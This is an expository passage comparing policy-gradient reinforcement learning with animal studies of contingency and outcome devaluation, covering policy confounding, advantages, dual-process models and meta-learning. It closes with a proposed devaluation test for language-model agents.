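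Over many steps, these corrections multiply and can become very noisy. Pan and Schölkopf instead estimate the contribution of luck. When a program learns from its own choices, its later advantages average zero in every situation, so they are unrelated to the luck that produced the situation. This no longer holds when the program learns from another policy's choices, and a method that leaves out luck can mistake its effects for those of the actions. Their correction doesn't require the other policy's probabilities, but it requires a model of how chance affects what happens next and data that cover the relevant possibilities. In the 2026 version, their program performed about as well as Rainbow, an established method, on 47 Atari games while using a tenth of the data.

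### Policy confounding

A program can also learn to ignore an important fact that it can observe. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe one cause, which they call policy confounding. A policy affects which situations occur together, so a program may come to rely on a correlation that holds only while it follows its usual route.

Suau later studied whether advantages reduce the problem. In the simplest task, Key2Door, a program moves along a corridor with seven locations, numbered 0 to 6. It has to collect a key at one end and then open a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it has the key. Reaching the door with the key earns 1, reaching it without the key earns nothing, and each step subtracts 0.01. Training always starts at location 2, near the key, so a well-trained program nearly always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, next to the door.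 It can therefore do well by moving right from location 6 without checking whether it has the key. This behaviour fails if a test starts the program at location 6 without the key.

Suau assumes that the baseline depends on a summary of the situation, such as location alone, while the action values use the full situation. The advantage of action a in situation s is then

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | summary)) × (Q(s, a) − average value of all other pairs)

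A pair is one situation together with one action. The average covers the other pairs with the same summary, weighted by how often each occurs. If each summary corresponds to only one situation, this gives the earlier identity between advantage and contingency, but if several situations share a summary, the advantage also includes the difference between them.

The table gives Suau's results for location 6, with a baseline that depends only on location.

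| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key | No key, left | No key, right | Key, left | Key, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | −0.657 | −0.695 | −0.033 | 0.305 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | −0.608 | −0.882 | −0.043 | 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | −0.456 | −0.960 | −0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | −0.321 | −0.985 | −0.051 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | −0.235 | −0.994 | −0.044 | 0.006 |

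The raw value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantage of moving right with the key falls from 0.305 to 0.006 as the agent comes to do this routinely, while moving right without the key has a large negative advantage. Suau argues that this keeps common experiences from outweighing rare but informative ones.

The table also shows a drawback of a baseline that ignores the key. Without the key, moving left is the better action, but its advantage is negative in every row because being at the door without the key is worse than average. The average update still favours left over right if the policy can see the key.

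As Suau acknowledges, using advantages does not change the exact gradient, so any benefit must come from individual updates. Suppose a program has the key and moves right 90% of the time. With raw values, the change in its log-odds of moving right, before multiplying by the step size, is +0.1 after a move right and −0.855 after a move left. With advantages, the changes are +0.0006 and +0.04. Both sets average +0.0045, but a small batch may contain only moves to the right. With raw values, such a batch greatly strengthens the tendency to move right, and in a neural network that change can carry over to location 6 without the key.

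Suau tested this in Key2Door and two other simple gridworlds, with PPO and REINFORCE and 10 random seeds. In Frozen T-Maze, a coloured signal at the start shows which of two goals to reach. A trained program can take a different path for each colour and then use its location instead of remembering the signal. This works until ice in the test version makes it slip between paths. In Diversion, the best route stays in the top row, so the program can ignore which row it is in until a detour forces it into the bottom one.

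Programs trained with advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three tasks. Programs trained with raw action values did poorly in the tests, and their choices had come to depend much less on the key, the signal or the row.

Normalising the advantages in each batch, as most versions of PPO do, removed the benefit in the Key2Door test. The last row of the table suggests why. In a batch taken only from location 6 with the key, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread would turn an advantage of 0.006 into about 0.33, so a routine success would again produce a large update. Suau suggests that this is why PPO generalised poorly in *Bad Habits* despite using advantages. Larger batches helped programs trained with raw values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

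Suau's theorem covers discrete situations and actions, and it no longer holds in this form if a network that ignores some variables also estimates the action values. The three tasks are simple and were designed to expose policy confounding, so Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones. Suau also says that advantages do not guarantee a causal representation.

The experiments also don't show which property of the advantage matters. In Frozen T-Maze, programs trained with raw action values settled on one path for each signal, while those trained with advantages kept using several. That variety alone would have taught them not to rely on location. The experiments compared advantages only with raw action values. A constant baseline close to the usual return would also shrink the updates from routine successes, so testing one would show whether the baseline has to depend on the situation.

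## Sensitivity to contingency without a representation of the outcome

A goal-directed action responds to changes in its contingency with an outcome and to changes in the outcome's value. Psychologists often treat these as signs of a single ability. *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, for instance, lists contingency degradation among tests of goal-directed control. A simple policy gradient is sensitive to contingency as it learns, but it does not represent what an action produces, so a change in the outcome's value cannot affect behaviour until the agent receives the outcome again.

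Rats can also lose one of the two abilities and keep the other. Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, cite evidence that a loss of dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum disrupts rats' response to contingency degradation but spares their response to devaluation. Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, cite a finding that damage to part of the orbitofrontal cortex affected the response to devaluation but not to degradation. Both abilities can also fail together. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that worked for pellets seemed to press out of habit both when free pellets degraded the contingency and when illness devalued the pellets. Yet they pressed less after eating their fill of pellets, so two ways of devaluing the same food can produce different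 results.

### A trained policy in the devaluation test

Suppose the program at the lever has learned to press in 90% of bins, because food follows 60% of presses and 20% of bins without a press. Each pellet counted as a reward of 1. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food harmful, so any future pellet will count as −1. The program makes no choices while the lever is away, so θ does not change. When the lever returns, the program still presses with probability 0.9.

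The test itself gives no food, so every reward is zero. Because the score averages zero, θ does not change on average, whatever the baseline. The program goes on pressing, exactly as it would if the food had kept its value. (Rats stop pressing when food stops. The program would do so only if pressing took effort.)

The program can adjust only when food returns. The table shows how long the adjustment takes with a step size of 0.1 if every update equals its average.

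| Value of a pellet after training | Effort per press | Net gain from a press | Bins until it presses half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Never |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No average change |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 2,700 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.4 | 330 |

Making the food harmful has the same effect as reversing the contingency, because the update contains only the product of the contingency and the food's value. For the same reason, the program cannot distinguish a lever that no longer delivers food from food that is no longer rewarding.

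θ also does not record which food the program earned. If two programs make the same choices and are rewarded at the same times, one with sugar and the other with grain, they end up with the same θ. If the experimenter then devalues sugar, nothing in the first program could make it press less than the second. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment did show such a difference, so they must have stored something that θ leaves out.

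Storing an estimate of each action's value would not help, because a learner that has stored 0.6 for pressing and 0.2 for not pressing will still prefer to press after the food is devalued. Perez and Dickinson note that such a learner has to experience the devalued outcome as a result of its action before it can adjust. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* also links this insensitivity to relying on a single stored value. A learner that stored the probability of food separately from the food's value could multiply 0.6 and 0.2 by the food's new value, −1, and stop pressing at once.

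*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) argues that policy-gradient methods rely on values, although some researchers favour them as models of animal behaviour because they appear not to. REINFORCE strengthens an action according to the total reward that followed it, and that total is a single-sample estimate of the action's value. The program discards the estimate after one update, so value guides its learning, but it has no stored value to use when it acts.

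Rats sometimes need new experience too. Perez and Dickinson describe experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in which hungry rats learned one action for food pellets and another for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without either reward. The rats favoured the sugar-water action only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. They had to learn what sugar water was worth when they were thirsty, but they could learn this by drinking it without performing the action, whereas the program can learn the new value only from rewards that follow its own choices.

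In simulations, switching learning off separates stored knowledge from new learning. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* did this after training, then compared tests with and without devaluation. The program at the lever would behave the same way in both tests.

### The same food or a different one

Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment, published by Balleine and Dickinson in 1998, in which hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one of two foods, with a probability of 0.05 per press. The experimenters then added free food with the same probability in every second without a press, as Hammond had done with water. Some rats got free food of the kind they were earning, and others got the other kind. The rats that got the same kind pressed less than the others.

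Let v_e be the value of the earned food and v_f the value of the free food. The gain from pressing is

0.05 × v_e − 0.05 × v_f

If both foods are worth 1, this is zero whether they are the same or different. The advantages are zero too, so a policy gradient has the same average update in both conditions. If pressing took effort, the program would slow down equally in both.

A separate ΔP for each food does distinguish the conditions:

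| | Free food the same | Free food different |
|---|---|---|
| ΔP of the earned food | 0 | 0.05 |
| ΔP of the other food | 0 | −0.05 |
| Gain from pressing if both are worth 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that keeping separate records is not enough to explain the rats' behavior. A learner with exact records of where each food came from, whose only goal was to get as much food as possible, would also have no reason to press more in the second condition, because each press adds a chance of one food and gives up an equal chance of the other.

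Perez and Dickinson reproduce the rats' behaviour by calculating a separate response strength for each food. They point out that when the foods differ, a rat can control which kind it gets but not how much. But the same cancellation is a problem for their model. For a simulated rat that responds in half the seconds, the correlation between responses and food is about 0.16 for the earned food and −0.16 for the free food. If both counted fully, they would add up to zero, which is also the correlation when the foods are the same. The simulation can therefore work only if the negative strength counts for less. This is awkward because their explanation of how animals avoid shocks depends on negative strengths. A response that prevents shocks has a negative correlation with something of negative value, and the product is positive, which favours responding.

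### Could satiety explain the difference?

A defender of the scalar account can reply that the foods differed in value to the rat. Animals tire of a food they eat often, so a rat that gets plenty of free grain may value sugar more. This difference would enter the policy gradient through the reward, so the policy would not need to distinguish between the foods.

Suppose each pellet lowers the value of its own kind by 0.01, starting from 1. In ten minutes, a rat that presses in 30% of seconds gets about 9 earned pellets and 21 free ones. If the foods differ, the earned food is then worth 0.91 and the free food 0.79, so the gain from pressing is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006. If the foods are the same, the gain is still zero. Satiety can therefore produce a difference in the right direction. But it also implies, oddly, that a rat that presses in 70% of seconds should slow down until it presses about half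 the time, because it eats more of the earned food than of the free food and its gain is −0.006.

Duan and colleagues tested marmosets that touched a screen for juice in 12-minute sessions. In one example, juice followed a touch with probability 0.1, and free juice came with probability 0.067 in each second without a touch. If the animals valued both juices equally, free juice of either kind reduced the gain from touching from 0.1 to 0.033. But the marmosets responded less only when the free juice matched the earned one. With a different free juice, they responded about as much as in sessions without free juice (p = 0.677). The decline with matching juice began early in the session, before the animals had drunk much.

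This is hard to reconcile with a learner that adds up all its juice, and the early decline counts against slow satiety, though marmosets might still tire of a flavour within a few sips. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest decline with the different juice, such as the one Jackson and colleagues found in their earlier marmoset experiment.

Another way to limit the role of satiety is to test the animals later without any food. Halbout and colleagues tested 30 rats this way. The rats had received either saline or one of two doses of cocaine daily for 15 days, about a month before training. They learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate ones. In a devaluation test, all three groups pressed less for whichever pellet they had just eaten for an hour. The experimenters then degraded one of the two contingencies, with both probabilities at 0.05, and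 later let the rats choose between the levers without delivering any pellets.

After ten days of free pellets, rats given the higher dose of cocaine pressed the degraded lever less than the other one (p = 0.02). The saline rats showed no significant preference (p = 0.44), although they had passed the devaluation test. Halbout and colleagues think these rats may have been slow to learn, partly because the two kinds of pellet were so alike. During those ten days, all the groups gradually pressed less on both levers, with no reliable difference between them. A scalar learner with a penalty for effort would do the same.

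Satiety during the test cannot explain the cocaine-treated rats' preference, but a scalar learner could have acquired the preference earlier, while satiety was lowering the value of the free food, and kept it. A stricter experiment would feed the rats some of the earned food before every session with a different free food, so that the earned food was always worth slightly less. A scalar learner should then press less when the foods differ than when they match. If the rats still pressed more when the foods differed, satiety could not be the reason.

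### Where different models put contingency

In Perez and Dickinson's model, the goal-directed system responds to both contingency and value, and the habit system responds to neither. A simple policy gradient responds only to contingency, so it matches neither system.

Rats can also learn contingencies that depend on a signal. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1991 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla in which one response produced food A and another produced food B during one signal, and the pairing was reversed during a second signal. After the experimenters devalued one food, rats made each response more often during the signal in which it had produced the other food. Each response and each signal had been paired with both foods equally often, so the rats must have learned which food followed each combination of signal and response. Perez and Dickinson acknowledge that their model cannot represent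 this. A policy gradient can learn separate response probabilities for each signal, but if the foods were worth the same in training, the rewards would not favour either response.

Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001) gave advantages a direct role in choosing actions. The model was partly a response to an experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence for a pellet. When tested while full, without pellets, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. They performed the first action less often only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full.

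Dayan's model has an evaluator that estimates V, a controller that chooses between actions by their advantages, and a habit system in which the situation prompts an action and motivation sets its vigour. Part of the evaluator is hard-wired to respond to the animal's current needs, so V can fall as soon as the animal is full. This explains the immediate effect on the action closest to the food. Part of the advantage depends on a learned record of where each action leads, and this part changes only after the animal tries the food in its new state.

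As the animal learns, the better action's advantage first rises and then falls towards zero. Likewise, the advantage of pressing the lever shrinks as the program comes to press in almost every bin. Dayan suggests that this is how an action becomes a habit. V then accounts for the whole prediction of reward. Because V has a hard-wired part, the habit would again respond to devaluation at once. Dayan does not work out how the habit takes over when the advantage reaches zero.

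A 1987 experiment by Dickinson and Dawson, which Perez and Dickinson also describe, gives independent evidence that motivation can act in this way. Hungry rats pressed a lever for pellets. Separately, one signal came with pellets and another with sugar water. When the rats were later thirsty, they pressed more during the sugar-water signal, although pressing had never produced sugar water. A policy-gradient learner with an added signal of this kind could press less after devaluation without any record of what the lever produces. Passing a devaluation test therefore does not always prove that an animal or program represents the outcome of its action. Tests with two actions and two foods in the same box are more convincing, because the box is a signal for both foods and cannot favour one action.

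Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits do not involve reward at all. In models of this type, a habit grows stronger each time the animal repeats an action. If h is the habit system's probability of pressing, it changes by

α × (y − h)

where y is 1 after a press and 0 otherwise. This is the REINFORCE rule with a reward of 1 in every bin and no baseline, except that another system chooses the actions. The habit gradually copies whatever that system does, so contingency affects it only indirectly. Perez and Dickinson object that the 2019 model can explain the different effects of devaluation on ratio and interval schedules only by adding arbitrary assumptions.

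Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, derived a related arrangement from a single objective. Their agent has a control policy π, which chooses the actions, and a default policy π₀, which learns to imitate it in a simpler form. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (complexity of π₀ + difference between π and π₀)

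where λ sets the importance of simplicity. For a single choice at the lever with a fixed default, the best log-odds of pressing for the control policy are the default's log-odds plus the net gain from pressing divided by λ.

Suppose λ is 0.1, pressing takes effort worth 0.05, and free food has reduced ΔP to zero. If the default policy presses half the time, the control policy should press 38% of the time. If long training has raised the default to 95%, the control policy should still press 92% of the time, and it will press much less only after the default has slowly fallen too. In simulations by Moskovitz and colleagues, the agent likewise took longer to give up an action after longer training, and removing the default policy weakened this effect. This persistence comes from the penalty for departing from the default, not from the slow learning of a saturated policy.

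| Model | What learns from contingency | What responds at once to a change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy gradient | The policy | Nothing |
| Perez and Dickinson | Goal-directed system | Goal-directed system |
| Dayan | Advantages | Hard-wired part of the evaluator |
| Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig | Goal-directed system | Goal-directed system |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Control policy | Control policy, if its input includes the goal |

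### Adapting without changing the weights

The program at the lever fails the devaluation test because its policy is a single number. A neural network trained by the same rule can take a description of the current goal as input and change its behaviour when that description changes, even if its weights (its adjustable numbers) stay fixed.

Moskovitz and colleagues used reward to train their agent to go to one of two places, with a cue showing which one was the goal. One place was the goal more often than the other. The complete agent went to the rarer goal when the cue indicated it. When the researchers removed the control network, leaving only the default network, the agent always went to the more common goal. Both networks had received the cue, but the default network had learned to ignore it because of the pressure to stay simple.

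*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* used a similar change as a devaluation test. A simulated agent learned to leave through a left exit, and the researchers then switched its goal input to the right exit. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps changed their behaviour significantly in the first trials. Agents trained for longer, up to 320,000 steps, were more habitual, so whether the same agent passes the test can depend on how long it has trained.

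A network can respond to a goal cue without representing outcomes. Suppose the program at the lever is trained with one signal when food is good and another when food is harmful. It will learn to press the lever when it receives the first signal and not when it receives the second. It would then pass a devaluation test that used the same signals, but it might have learned only two separate habits. A better test would use a combination that training never rewarded. For example, the program could learn that one lever produces sugar and another grain, and learn from other tasks what a signal for "sugar is harmful" means. If it then avoided the sugar lever the first time the signal appeared there, it must have combined the two facts.

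Networks can also learn to adapt to new contingencies, which researchers call meta-reinforcement learning. Suppose a program plays many games, each with ten choices between two levers. In each game, one lever, chosen at random, always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. A policy that ignores earlier choices and rewards averages 5 per game. A network with a memory of its last choice and reward can learn to repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one, which averages 9.5. Policy gradient training favours this strategy because it increases the total reward. After training, the network makes at most one mistake in each new game, even with its weights frozen.

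The policy gradient has then produced a second learning process, which runs in the network's memory and can have different properties from the first. Moskovitz and colleagues report that recurrent networks can develop computations that use a model of the task. The second process's abilities depend on its inputs and training. The network in the lever game receives only information about whether its choice was rewarded, so it would still fail a devaluation test. To pass, it would need input about which outcome each lever produced, and training on games in which the values of the outcomes changed.

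A prompt can describe an outcome and its value to a large language model in words. Suppose an agent has learned by reward to book the cheapest train. If its user then explains that the company will refund any fare, the agent may choose the fastest train without further training. This message tests devaluation because it reduces the value of a low fare without specifying which train to book. An instruction to book the fastest train would test only whether the agent follows instructions.

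Training by reward could still make a language model less sensitive to such messages, as longer training did in the simulated agents. One could test this by giving the same message to copies of the model saved at different stages of training and measuring how often each changes its choice. Each copy should also answer a question about what the message means, to distinguish failing to act on the message from failing to understand it.
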